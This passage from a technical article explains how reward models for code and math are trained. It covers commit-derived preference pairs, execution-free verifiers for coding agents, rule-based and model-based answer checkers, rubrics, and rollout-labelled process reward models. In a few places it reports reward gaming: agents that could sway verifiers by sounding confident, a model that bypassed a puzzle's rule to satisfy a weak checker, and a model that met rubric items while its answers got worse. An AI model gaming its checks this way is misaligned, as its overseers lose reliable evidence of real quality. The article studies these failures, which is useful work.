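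A language model can rate aspects of code quality that tests cannot decide. CodeUltraFeedback uses this method, so its labels depend on the judging model's preferences. Themis's largest source is instead a record of code changes that programmers made and kept.

### Turning commits into preference pairs

A commit is a saved change to a project's files, with a short message from the programmer about what changed. If the message is "avoid sorting the list twice", the file before the change and the file after it make a natural preference pair, with the later version as the chosen answer. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues had already used commits in this way. But the later version isn't always better. Programmers also add features, change several things at once and introduce bugs, so most of the work is filtering out unsuitable commits.

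Paul and colleagues searched GitHub's public archive for commits that changed a single file in an openly licensed project, and dropped those with messages such as "wip" or "yolo". They sorted the rest by correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. They used language models to generate search terms for each criterion, such as "memory leak" or "sql injection", then trained small classifiers on the matching commits to find more of the same kind. They kept a commit only if nobody had later reversed it and it belonged to a merged pull request, meaning a proposed change that the project had accepted. The project also needed at least 15 stars, five contributors and ten reported issues.

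Next, several language models read the old file, the new file and the message. They gave each change two scores from 1 to 5, one for how much it improved the code on the relevant criterion and one for how closely it focused on that criterion. Paul and colleagues used the models' consensus to remove changes with mixed or unclear aims.

Each pair of answers still needed a question, so a model read both versions and wrote a task that an experienced developer would be equally likely to answer with either one. For the median commit, it might write "How do I get the median of a list in Python?" It wrote tasks in the style of search queries, Stack Overflow posts, contest problems and university assignments.

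Only the task in a commit pair is synthetic. People wrote both answers, and their decision to replace one with the other supplied the label. Models could discard the pair but not reverse its order. The code is very likely human-written because the training commits all date from before March 2019, when few programmers had a language model to help them.

Commits make up a little over a third of the 350,000 or so training pairs. The other large sources are more synthetic.

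| Source | Pairs | What decides the order |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub commits | 126,586 | The later version wins, if models agree on its purpose |
| CodeR-Pile, a code search dataset | 77,153 | Code that fits the query beats a near miss |
| Existing answers with inserted bugs | 54,969 | The original beats a copy that a model has broken |
| ProSec | 37,690 | A synthetic security fix beats the vulnerable version |
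| Venus and CodeNet | 38,603 | The chosen program is at least five times as efficient |

When inserting bugs, the model had to keep the look of the original program and avoid any name or comment that would reveal the bug.

### One reward model for five criteria

Which of two programs is better can depend on the criterion. A version full of low-level tricks may be faster but less readable, so if the criterion isn't specified, the reward model can receive contradictory labels for the same pair. Paul and colleagues therefore put the criterion in a prompt, p, before the task. About 65% of the training pairs came with a single criterion, 20% with a list of all five, and 15% with no such prompt.

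They started from Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and trained them first on about 110,000 general preference pairs and then on the code pairs. For a task x, a chosen answer y_c with score r_c and a rejected answer with score r_r, the loss is

loss = −ln σ(r_c − r_r) − λ · ln P(y_c | p, x) + μ · (r_c + r_r)²

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), and λ and μ are small weights. The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. In the second, P is the probability that the model would itself write the chosen answer, so the model has to remain able to produce good code while it learns to score it. This limits how far its internal representations can drift towards quirks of the training pairs.

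The last term penalizes scores far from zero. (The formula in *Themis* has the opposite sign, which would reward large scores, but the accompanying text describes a penalty.) With scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the square of their sum is 6.25. Adding 10 to both leaves the Bradley-Terry term unchanged but raises the square to 506.25. The penalty therefore gives the scores a fixed zero point, which Bradley-Terry training lacks. Its weight needs to be small, because weights of 0.1 and 0.5 squeezed the scores together and lowered accuracy.

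The criterion prompts helped slightly. An 8B model trained without them chose correctly on 87.9% of the test pairs. The model trained with them reached 88.2% when the prompt listed all five criteria and 89.8% when it named the relevant one.

Paul and colleagues also trained models on one criterion at a time. Training on correctness pairs improved judgments on the other four criteria more than training on those criteria improved judgments of correctness. Their explanation is that changes to what a program does often tidy it or speed it up as well. This is plausible, but it implies that many of the "single-purpose" pairs serve more than one purpose. None of the specialized models matched the full model, even on its own criterion, though the full model's advantage may come partly from having trained on more pairs. Merging the specialized models into one produced a model that scored more than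 ten points below joint training without prompts, probably because each had learned a different scoring scale.

Transfer between programming languages was stronger. Training on 50,000 pairs gave 85.3% accuracy when the pairs covered all eight languages, 81.4% when they were all in Java, and 78.6% when they were all in Python.

### Results, and how much the benchmark favours Themis

The benchmark, Themis-CodeRewardBench, has about 8,900 pairs in C, C#, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Ruby. A reward model is right on a pair if it scores the chosen answer higher than the rejected one, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

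| Reward model | All pairs | Correctness | Speed | Memory | Readability | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis-RM-32B | 91.8 | 94.3 | 85.0 | 95.2 | 87.6 | 94.6 |
| Themis-RM-8B | 89.8 | 91.8 | 83.7 | 92.0 | 86.1 | 93.3 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 81.2 | 87.7 | 67.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 80.0 | 87.3 | 64.6 | 71.6 | 75.1 | 75.0 |
| CodeScaler-8B | 79.1 | 87.4 | 61.3 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.3 |
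| AceCodeRM-32B | 63.0 | 73.7 | 57.9 | 40.5 | 46.4 | 49.6 |

More than half of the pairs concern correctness, so a model that judges little else well can still get a high overall score. AceCoder's 32B reward model does worse than guessing on memory and readability. CodeScaler is a Skywork model trained further on test results, which didn't change its accuracy on correctness and slightly lowered it on speed, readability and security. Paul and colleagues describe existing reward models as largely unusable for judging efficiency and security. That description fits AceCoder's model but is too harsh on the best general-purpose models, which are right about three times in four on security without any training aimed at it.

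Themis's lead may be inflated because its training and test pairs partly come from the same pipeline. Paul and colleagues separated the commits by project and by date, with all the test commits falling between June 2019 and January 2021, which rules out simple copying. But both sets were built using the same kind of search, the same model votes and the same method of writing tasks, so a reward model could learn the pipeline's criteria for improvement, or incidental features of later versions, such as extra checks. The pipeline supplied about 39% of the test pairs overall, but roughly nine tenths of those on memory and readability and more than three quarters of those on security.

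Comparing two models of equal size on individual parts of the benchmark gives a better idea of how far the advantage extends.

| Test pairs | Number | Link to Themis's training data | Themis-RM-8B | Skywork 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability commits | 1,371 | Same pipeline | 88.4 | 77.0 |
| NoFunEval maintainability fixes | 128 | None listed | 60.9 | 54.7 |
| Security commits | 769 | Same pipeline | 92.7 | 76.2 |
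| CodePrefBench security fixes | 173 | Similar synthetic fixes | 94.8 | 65.9 |
| ECCO, slow and fast programs | 399 | Training part of the same set | 84.2 | 64.9 |
| EvalPerf, slow and fast programs | 212 | None listed | 82.6 | 70.8 |
| DebugEval, buggy and fixed programs | 724 | None listed | 97.2 | 97.5 |

The gain on speed looks real, since it holds on EvalPerf, whose programs were written by models rather than taken from commits. There is no gain on ordinary bugs. The results on readability are weak. The lead on NoFunEval is eight pairs out of 128, which could easily be chance. Even Themis-RM-32B falls from 90.2% on the pipeline's own readability commits to 59.4% on NoFunEval, where a general-purpose model with 1.8 billion parameters scored 67.2%. NoFunEval relies on the rules of the static analyser CodeQL, which reflect a narrow idea of maintainability, so the low scores don't prove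 that Themis-RM misjudges readable code. They do mean that almost all the evidence that it can judge readability comes from its own kind of data.

Themis-RM-8B's wider training data brought no advantage on contest problems, where tests can supply the labels. Paul and colleagues had reward models rank 40 programs for each problem and measured how well the top ten captured the fully correct ones. On Python, Themis-RM-8B scored 96.3 and CodeScaler-8B scored 96.4.

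### Human votes on running programs

Programmers usually read code before approving a commit, but someone who asks for a web page or a game is more likely to judge it by running it. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a public website to collect judgments from people who have run the code. A user types a request, two anonymous models each write a program, and the site runs both. It shows the results only when both are ready, so the faster model gains no advantage. The user can click through the running programs and edit their code before voting for one of them, for a tie, or for "both bad".

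In five months the site gathered more than 14,000 conversations, some of them from 15 volunteer experts. Zhuo and colleagues kept the 4,731 votes from conversations that had at least two rounds and in which the code had run. They then had 15 general-purpose language models predict each vote as A, B or a tie, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time. Each model predicted the votes once from the code alone and once with the execution output, which could include text logs, plots and screenshots.

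The best model was right 59.7% of the time when given only the code. With the output as well, the best accuracy was 66.2%, and 13 of the 15 models improved.

| Model | All votes, code only | All votes, with output | Diagrams, code only | Diagrams, with output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 58.7 | 66.2 | 56.4 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.7 | 64.1 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 63.8 | 55.7 | 69.8 |
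| InternVL3-78B | 57.3 | 46.8 | 49.7 | 39.2 |

Screenshots helped many of the models most on diagrams, probably because it is hard to picture a drawing from the code that produces it. InternVL3-78B and a smaller model from the same family got worse with screenshots, so a model must also be able to use them.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Themis-RM's higher score of 91.8%, because the two tests are very different. The models here had to make a three-way choice, which is harder than the two-way choice Themis-RM faced. The Themis pipeline discarded commits when its models disagreed about their purpose, while Zhuo and colleagues kept close calls and matters of taste. Each of their conversations also has only one user's vote, so it is unknown how often a second user would have agreed. The models were given only opening screenshots, whereas voters could play the game or press the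 buttons. All the models were general-purpose ones from 2025 or earlier, prompted to act as judges. The experiment didn't include trained reward models such as Themis-RM, so it doesn't show how well a model trained on commits would predict users' preferences. It does show a limit of any reward model that only reads code, since part of what people care about is visible only when the program runs.

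### Agents that work in whole repositories

Tests can also be used to check a coding agent's work, but running them takes substantial resources. An agent is a language model that works in many steps. Given a bug report and a repository (a project's full set of files), it searches the code, runs commands, edits files and submits a patch. The record of these steps is called a trajectory. Running a repository's tests requires a working copy of the whole project, and the tests may be too specific or have little to do with the reported bug. Several groups have therefore trained reward models, often called execution-free verifiers, that read the trajectory and score it without running anything.

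The labels still usually come from tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) used 1,318 successful trajectories and an equal number of failed ones to train a model to answer YES or NO. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, did the same with up to 100,000 trajectories. A trajectory counted as a success if its patch passed the tests that had failed because of the bug. Each label marks a single attempt as right or wrong, so no pairs are needed. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75.

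When the reward model was trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories, giving it more attempts to choose from could lower the success rate, as also happened with AceCoder's reward model on MBPP. A model with a 32,000-token context window could fit only 12.5% of the trajectories in full, while one with a 256,000-token window could fit them all, and the success rate of its choices was seven points higher.

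Shum and colleagues tested SWE-RM on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. Using SWE-RM to choose among 32 attempts raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0%, and that of the larger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. The best of the rival methods that write their own tests and pick the attempt that does best on them reached 54.6% and 67.6%. The benchmark's own tests determined success, so these results show that SWE-RM is good at predicting which patches will pass those tests, but they don't measure whether the chosen patches were readable or secure.

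In reinforcement learning, tests and scores worked best together. An attempt that fixed the issue received a reward of 1 plus its SWE-RM score, a finished attempt that failed received the score alone, and an unfinished one received the score minus 0.5. The tests kept the reward for every success at or above that for every failure, and the score ranked the attempts within each group. The model trained this way reached 54.8%, against 51.8% with tests alone. With the score alone, the model improved quickly at first but levelled off lower than with both.

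A reward model that is good at picking the best attempt can still be unsuitable for training an agent. Shum and colleagues compared two early versions of a reward model that improved results by almost the same amount when used to choose among attempts, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training was stable with one version but collapsed with the other. The version that led to collapse was worse at separating successes from failures across the whole range of attempts, and its scores predicted the chance of success poorly. Best-of-N selection hides these faults because only the top-scoring attempt matters, whereas reinforcement learning uses every score.

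A reward model that is given the agent's full trajectory can also be misled by the agent's comments on its own progress. *R2E-Gym* (2025) reports that execution-free verifiers relied heavily on these comments and less on the patch. In one example, the verifier accepted an incorrect fix after giving most of its attention to such comments. An agent in training could exploit this by learning to sound confident.

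Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, tried to avoid this problem by deleting the agent's reasoning before any comparison. Their method makes preference pairs from attempts that share a test result. The agent's own model compares two failed attempts at the same issue and judges which made more useful progress, such as finding the right file. The model has access to the project's real fix when judging, but not when working on the issue. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these judgments into a bonus or penalty of at most 0.15, so a failed attempt cannot outrank a successful one.

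The gains over training with tests alone were small. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-14B rose from 32.1% to 34.7% and Qwen3-32B from 34.4% to 35.5%. The gain for Qwen3-32B is smaller than the spread between repeated runs. Random bonuses of the same size did not produce the same gains, which suggests that the comparisons carried some information.

Other projects change what the reward model scores or where its labels come from. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) scores each possible next action, so the agent can change course before finishing a bad attempt. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) covers the common case where a person works with the agent and there is no test suite to judge the result. Its reward model learns to predict 24 features of the agent's behaviour, along with human feedback in the few cases where it exists. Although trained mainly on these signals, the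 model also helped on SWE-bench. On the attempts where reranking was possible, using it to choose the best of eight beat a random choice by 15.9 points, and stopping once an attempt looked good enough gained 17.7 points with 83% fewer attempts.

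## Labelling solutions by checking the final answer

For a mathematics problem, a known reference answer can replace a test suite. A model writes several solutions to each problem, and a program pairs each solution that reaches the reference answer with each one that doesn't. The solution that reaches the answer is the chosen one in each pair.

Suppose the problem is to find the probability that two fair dice add up to 9. Four of the 36 possible rolls do, so the reference answer is 1/9. A model writes eight solutions. The checker can simplify fractions but can't parse answers written in words.

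| Solution | Final answer | Reasoning | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/9 | Sound | Correct |
| 2 | 1/9 | Sound | Correct |
| 3 | 4/36 | Sound | Correct |
| 4 | one in nine | Sound | Incorrect |
| 5 | 1/9 | Assumes nine equally likely totals | Correct |
| 6 | 2/21 | Ignores the order of the dice | Incorrect |
| 7 | 1/11 | Assumes eleven equally likely totals | Incorrect |
| 8 | 1/12 | Misses one of the four rolls | Incorrect |

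Four solutions labelled correct and four labelled incorrect make 16 pairs. Nine of these correctly rank a sound solution (1, 2 or 3) above a wrong one (6, 7 or 8). Two of the eight labels are bad, and they affect the other seven pairs. Three of those rank a sound solution above solution 4, which is just as good, three rank the faulty solution 5 above a solution with a wrong answer, and one ranks solution 5 above solution 4, which is backwards.

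If k of n solutions count as correct, they make k(n − k) pairs, so a problem that the model always or never solves yields none. If the model solves a problem 95% of the time, all eight solutions will be correct in 66% of cases. At 99%, this rises to 92%. A fixed set of problems therefore yields fewer pairs as models improve.

### From GSM8K to AceMath

The method goes back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), from OpenAI. The team collected GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school math problems written by people. They trained a version of GPT-3 on the 7,500 training problems, only briefly because longer training made its solutions too alike, and then sampled 100 solutions to each problem. Their reward model, which they called a verifier, learned to predict whether each individual solution was correct, without using pairs.

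Choosing the solution the verifier scored highest out of 100 helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Accuracy began to fall beyond 400 solutions, as it later did with AceCoder's reward model on MBPP. A small verifier could improve the results of a much larger model, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a sign that verifiers may often rely on coarse cues instead of checking the work.

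By 2024, the datasets were far larger. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, with six solutions each, for Alibaba's mathematics reward model. They dropped problems whose solutions were all correct or all incorrect. To keep the remaining problems from being too simple, they added solutions from models of different sizes and from intermediate versions of the models. A problem that a large model always solves can still yield pairs if a smaller model sometimes fails.

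Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AceMath*, document a similar recipe from Nvidia in more detail. They had 14 language models write 56 solutions to each of 350,000 problems, four per model. A rule-based program then marked a solution as correct if its final answer matched GPT-4o-mini's. GPT-4o-mini was weaker at mathematics than the best open models of the time. When its answer was wrong, the program marked correct solutions as incorrect and solutions with the same wrong answer as correct.

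Next, they ranked the solutions with Alibaba's reward model. They sampled from the 14 highest-scoring correct solutions and the 14 lowest-scoring incorrect ones, keeping six per problem with a balance of both kinds. Choosing low-scoring incorrect solutions tends to leave out correct ones that the program wrongly rejected, because those usually score well. It probably also leaves out many near misses, which would have been the most useful mistakes to learn from.

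To keep the reward model from favouring one style of writing, Liu and colleagues added short solutions to 2,000 multiple-choice problems, and their own models' solutions to 30,000 problems. The final set had 356,000 problems. If k of a problem's six solutions are correct, its loss is

loss = −[1 / (k(6 − k))] · Σ ln σ(r_correct − r_incorrect)

where the sum runs over every pair of a correct and an incorrect solution. This is the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over the pairs, so each problem has the same weight however many pairs it yields. Three correct solutions make nine pairs, but the model has to process only six texts. Training on the pairs separately gave similar accuracy and took 3.7 times as long.

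Liu and colleagues tested the result on seven benchmarks. For each problem, they drew eight solutions at random from 64 written by eight models, and recorded how often the selected solution was correct.

| Selection method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Best general-purpose reward model tested | 62.84 |
| Most common answer among the eight | 64.95 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 67.41 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | 68.46 |
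| AceMath-72B-RM | 69.53 |
| Any of the eight correct | 77.21 |

Choosing the most common answer, which needs no reward model, beat every general-purpose reward model. AceMath's larger model achieved 37% of the remaining possible improvement. Its lead over Alibaba's model is small, and the two models aren't independent because AceMath used Alibaba's model to help choose its training data. At least four of the eight models that generated the test solutions had also generated training solutions.

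Choosing low-scoring rejected solutions made little difference. The 7B model scored 67.07 when the rejected solutions were sampled at random instead. Training the 72B model to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, as Cobbe and colleagues had done, lowered its score to 68.66.

In a harder test, RewardMath, a reward model must pick the one correct solution out of ten. AceMath-72B-RM picked it 68.94% of the time. Several older reward models scored only 20% to 37%, though they had scored above 95% when choosing between two solutions to the same problems. In the two-solution test, a person had written the correct solution and GPT-4 the incorrect one, so a reward model could do well by recognizing the writing style.

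### Correct answers marked wrong

Rule-based checkers turn both answers into numbers or formulas and test whether they are equal. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on solutions to four sets of mathematics problems, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on a set of difficult problems. On general science questions, one of the three accepted just 47% of the correct answers.

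The important figure for preference pairs is the share of rejected solutions that are actually correct, which rises as the model improves. Suppose a checker accepts 86% of correct answers and no incorrect ones. If a model solves 40 problems out of 100, the checker rejects its 60 wrong solutions and about six correct ones, so 9% of the rejected solutions are correct. If the model solves 80, the checker rejects 20 wrong solutions and about 11 correct ones, which raises the share to 36%.

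Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found a similar share in practice. They had two language models recheck 226,000 solutions that a rule-based checker had rejected. Both models judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 such cases found only one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary language in one of the two answers being compared, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

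The accuracy of these labels depends heavily on how a project sets up its checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, describes an audit that rewrote reference answers in mathematically equivalent forms. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. The audit also found a rare case of wrong answers being accepted, in which a checker passed answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

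A language model can recognize many of the equivalent answers that rules miss. Huang and colleagues gave several models only the solutions that a rule-based checker had not accepted. One of these models was a small checker from *General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), trained for science and other subjects. The figures are percentages, averaged over the four problem sets.

| Checker | Accepted answers that were correct | Correct answers accepted |
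|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 17 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 | 51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79 | 59 |
| xVerify-3B, trained as a checker | 90 | 78 |
| General-Reasoner's 1.5B checker | 90 | 86 |

Training mattered more than size here. However, language models tend to accept too many incorrect answers. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of incorrect ones.

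Huang and colleagues therefore combined the two, consulting the model only when the rules rejected an answer. This raised the share of correct answers accepted by about three percentage points, and more than 98% of accepted answers were still correct. In reinforcement learning, the combination scored 57.3% on average across six benchmarks, against 55.0% with rules alone. (A policy in training can also learn to exploit a learned checker's mistakes, which a fixed set of pairs doesn't allow.)

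*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that a strong model-based checker matters most when answers are hard to verify. On competition problems with plain numerical answers, rule-based checks are often enough. Builders of preference pairs don't need a label for every solution, so they can be more cautious and discard any solution on which the rules and the model disagree.

Some disagreements have no clear answer. If the reference answer is 26.3 and the solution's answer is 26.32, whether it counts as correct depends on how much rounding the question allows. *AutoVerifier* (2026), a method with an average accuracy of 93.05%, gives examples in which equivalence depends on assumptions the question doesn't state.

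### Correct answers from bad reasoning

Even a perfect answer checker would accept solution 5 in the dice example. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that some of their "correct" solutions reached the right number through flawed reasoning. The reward model then learns to give such reasoning a high score.

The risk of labelling a flawed solution as correct is greatest when answers are easy to guess. Suppose a model knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It will guess correctly on about another 20% of the set, so half of the solutions labelled correct rely on a guess. A numerical answer to an open question, such as 1,729, is much harder to guess, though two errors can still cancel out. Finding these cases requires labels for individual steps.

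A reward model trained only on final-answer labels can still learn something about reasoning. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that one such model, from Alibaba, located faulty steps better than some open models trained to do so.

### Science questions and generated puzzles

Outside mathematics, reference answers are harder to collect and take more varied forms. Ma and colleagues began with about 5 million entries from educational websites and question-and-answer forums. They returned to the original pages and kept questions with a clear answer written by a person. They then used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to select about a million questions with short, checkable answers.

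A second Gemini model wrote eight solutions to each question. Ma and colleagues dropped questions as too easy if all eight solutions were correct, and as probably faulty if all eight were wrong. The second rule also removes good questions that were too hard for that model. About 230,000 questions remained, in subjects including physics, chemistry, finance and the humanities.

A model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on Gemini's verdicts, checks the answers. It takes the question, the reference answer and the short final answer, then writes out its reasoning and ends with true or false. In one example, the reference answer for the work done in pushing a box is 4.9 J and the solution gives 4.9 N·m. A rule-based checker marked the solution wrong, even though the units are equivalent.

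Ma and colleagues used these verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning rather than to make pairs. After training, Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from 51.6% to 62.8% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, and from 26.3% to 42.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The new questions and the new checker were introduced together, so we can't tell from these scores how much the checker contributed. Huang and colleagues isolated the checker's effect and found that, on the same questions, adding a model to a rule-based checker improved results by 3.6 points.

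Another approach uses no checker and scores a solution by how probable its reasoning makes the reference answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a test on general questions in which this score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model-based one.

Logic puzzles avoid doubtful reference answers because a program can generate each puzzle with its solution. To make a seating puzzle, for example, it can pick a random seating plan and add true clues until no other plan fits. It can generate unlimited puzzles this way and make them harder by adding people. Yu and colleagues name Reasoning Gym, Enigmata and SynLogic among the projects that generate checkable reasoning tasks.

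However, a known solution doesn't guarantee a good check. Gupta and Joshi describe puzzles in which a model had to find the rule that sorts examples into groups. The checker tested only whether the examples ended up in the right groups. After training, one model skipped the rule on up to 74% of the hard puzzles and listed each example's group instead. A stricter checker that used equivalent versions of the puzzles prevented this.

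If there is no reference answer, the model's own most common answer can take its place. At the start of one such training run, only 37% of these majority answers were right, yet 92% of the resulting correct-or-incorrect labels were. This can happen when the model's answers are scattered, because most solutions then differ from the majority answer and are labelled incorrect, which is usually right even when the majority answer is also wrong. But the 92% overstates how well these labels would work for preference pairs. On the 63% of problems where the majority answer is wrong, every solution labelled correct has that wrong answer, so every pair would have a wrong chosen solution.

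### Tasks without a checkable answer

Many reasoning tasks have no single correct answer to check a solution against. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks as examples. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) adds safety-critical decisions, customer service and teaching. For these tasks, developers use human comparisons, reward models trained on those comparisons, or language models as judges.

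Proofs in ordinary language also belong here, since the reasoning is the answer. Language models are still unreliable at checking these proofs. On the proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning setting, accepted 78.9% of the valid proofs and rejected 73.3% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones.

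A written rubric splits such a judgment into smaller questions by listing what a good answer should contain, often with points for each item. A language model then decides which items an answer meets. For a question about treating a minor burn, a rubric might give three points for recommending cool running water and two for explaining when to see a doctor. An answer that does both gets five points, and one that recommends only the water gets three. The two answers can then form a preference pair, or the score can serve directly as a reward.

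These smaller questions are easier, but judges still make errors on them. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, a weak judge was compared with a panel of stronger models. It wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet items on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics, and it missed 6.8% of met items on the medical rubrics and 4.4% on the science ones. In another study, 18 judges assessed the harder half of a set of disputed items. Their accuracy, with met and unmet items weighted equally, ranged from 55.65% to 84.81%, where guessing would give 50%.

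A rubric can also leave out something important, and a better judge doesn't fix that. When a team trained a model with a strong judge and a medical rubric, the judge's errors did not grow during training. But the model learned to meet the rubric's criteria at the expense of the overall quality of its answers, and other judges comparing answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of the prompts.

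Writing the rubric from a good reference answer helps. Models trained on rubrics written this way scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a test of medical advice, compared with 32.0 for models trained on rubrics written without reference answers.

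## Labelling reasoning steps by completing the solution many times

Solution 5 in the dice example reached 1/9 by assuming nine equally likely totals, and it passed the answer check. A process reward model scores each step, so it could catch the false assumption, but training one requires step labels. People supplied the first large set of labels. Many later projects have used rollouts, in which a model completes the solution many times from a given step and a program counts how often the completions reach the known answer.

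### The human labels that rollouts replaced

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) describes how OpenAI built PRM800K, the human-labelled set. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, with one step per line. Labellers marked a step as positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

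Labellers stopped at the first negative step, because one mistake is enough to make a solution wrong. It is also unclear what counts as a correct step after a mistake, since a later step can follow logically from a false premise. Before starting the main work, each labeller had to answer 30 test questions and agree with the researchers on at least 75% of them.

Most of the labelled solutions had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, which meant that the model had scored at least one step incorrectly. As a result, only 14.2% of the labelled solutions reach the correct answer, although 73.1% of the steps are correct. Lightman and colleagues tested this selection method in a simulation, using a large reward model in place of the labellers, and found it about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling randomly chosen solutions.

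The trained model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. Three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a score of 0.41. When choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, the model picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out MATH problems. It beat majority voting, which takes the most common answer, and an outcome reward model trained on a much larger set. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

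An earlier study of grade-school problems had found no such advantage. Lightman and colleagues attributed the difference to scale, because in their tests a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of final-answer labels.

### Math-Shepherd: counting successful completions

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) replaced the labellers with a language model that finishes partial solutions, often called a completer. To label a step, the completer starts from the problem and the solution up to and including that step, and writes N rollouts. If c of them reach the reference answer, the step can receive either of two labels:

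soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 if c ≥ 1, and 0 if c = 0

Math-Shepherd used eight rollouts per step. If three of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

The reward model outputs a probability r for each step, and training usually minimizes the cross-entropy loss

loss = −[y · ln r + (1 − y) · ln(1 − r)]

where y is the label. With a soft label of 0.375, this loss is lowest at r = 0.375. The reward model therefore learns to forecast how often the completer will succeed from that step, which isn't the same as judging whether the step is correct.

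On 160 steps from GSM8K solutions, labels based on four rollouts per step matched human labels 86% of the time. Using more rollouts lowered this agreement, probably because each extra rollout is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step.

### Finding the first wrong step with fewer rollouts

Labelling every step this way takes a lot of compute. With eight rollouts per step, a ten-step solution needs 80 completions, and 860,000 such solutions would need about 69 million. PRM800K had shown that the position of the first mistake is enough for training, so later methods search for that position directly.

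OmegaPRM, the method in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), uses binary search to find the first error in a solution with a wrong final answer, such as an error at step 7 of an eight-step solution.

1. The completer continues from the end of step 4. At least one rollout succeeds, so the method treats the first four steps as correct.
2. The completer continues from the end of step 6. A rollout succeeds again, so the mistake must be in step 7 or 8.
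3. The completer continues from the end of step 7. Every rollout fails, so step 7 is the first wrong step.

Three rounds of eight rollouts make 24, while checking the steps in order would have taken 56. Doubling the length of a solution adds only one round, so the saving grows with length.

The search relies on rollouts succeeding before the first mistake and failing after it, so one rollout that recovers from a mistake can send it to the wrong steps. If step 3 is wrong but a rollout from the end of step 4 still reaches the correct answer, the search moves on to steps 5 to 8 and never returns to step 3.

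OmegaPRM also reuses its rollouts. Each is a complete solution with a known outcome, so the method can search the failed ones for their first mistakes. The solutions form a tree with shared early steps, and Monte Carlo tree search, a technique used in game-playing programs, picks the branch to examine next. *MM-PRM* (2025), which labels steps for mathematics problems with images, describes tree search as the most effective automatic method. Tree search makes labelling more efficient and varied, but a successful rollout still shows only that the correct answer can be reached from that step.

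Two later projects adjust the number of rollouts to the difficulty of the task. In one of them, *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2025) examined 22,000 failed solutions and found that the first mistake tends to come earlier on harder problems. Their binary search therefore starts at an earlier step on hard problems and a later one on easy problems. This and the varying number of rollouts cut the computation needed for labelling by 64% compared with checking the steps in order.

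Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *From Static to Dynamic*, begin with six rollouts at each step and go up to 32 if the success rate is still uncertain. A nine-billion-parameter model guided by the resulting reward model reached 76.2% on MATH500, the 500 problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out. But the paper lists MATH500 as a source of training problems, so the score may be inflated.

### From step labels to preference pairs

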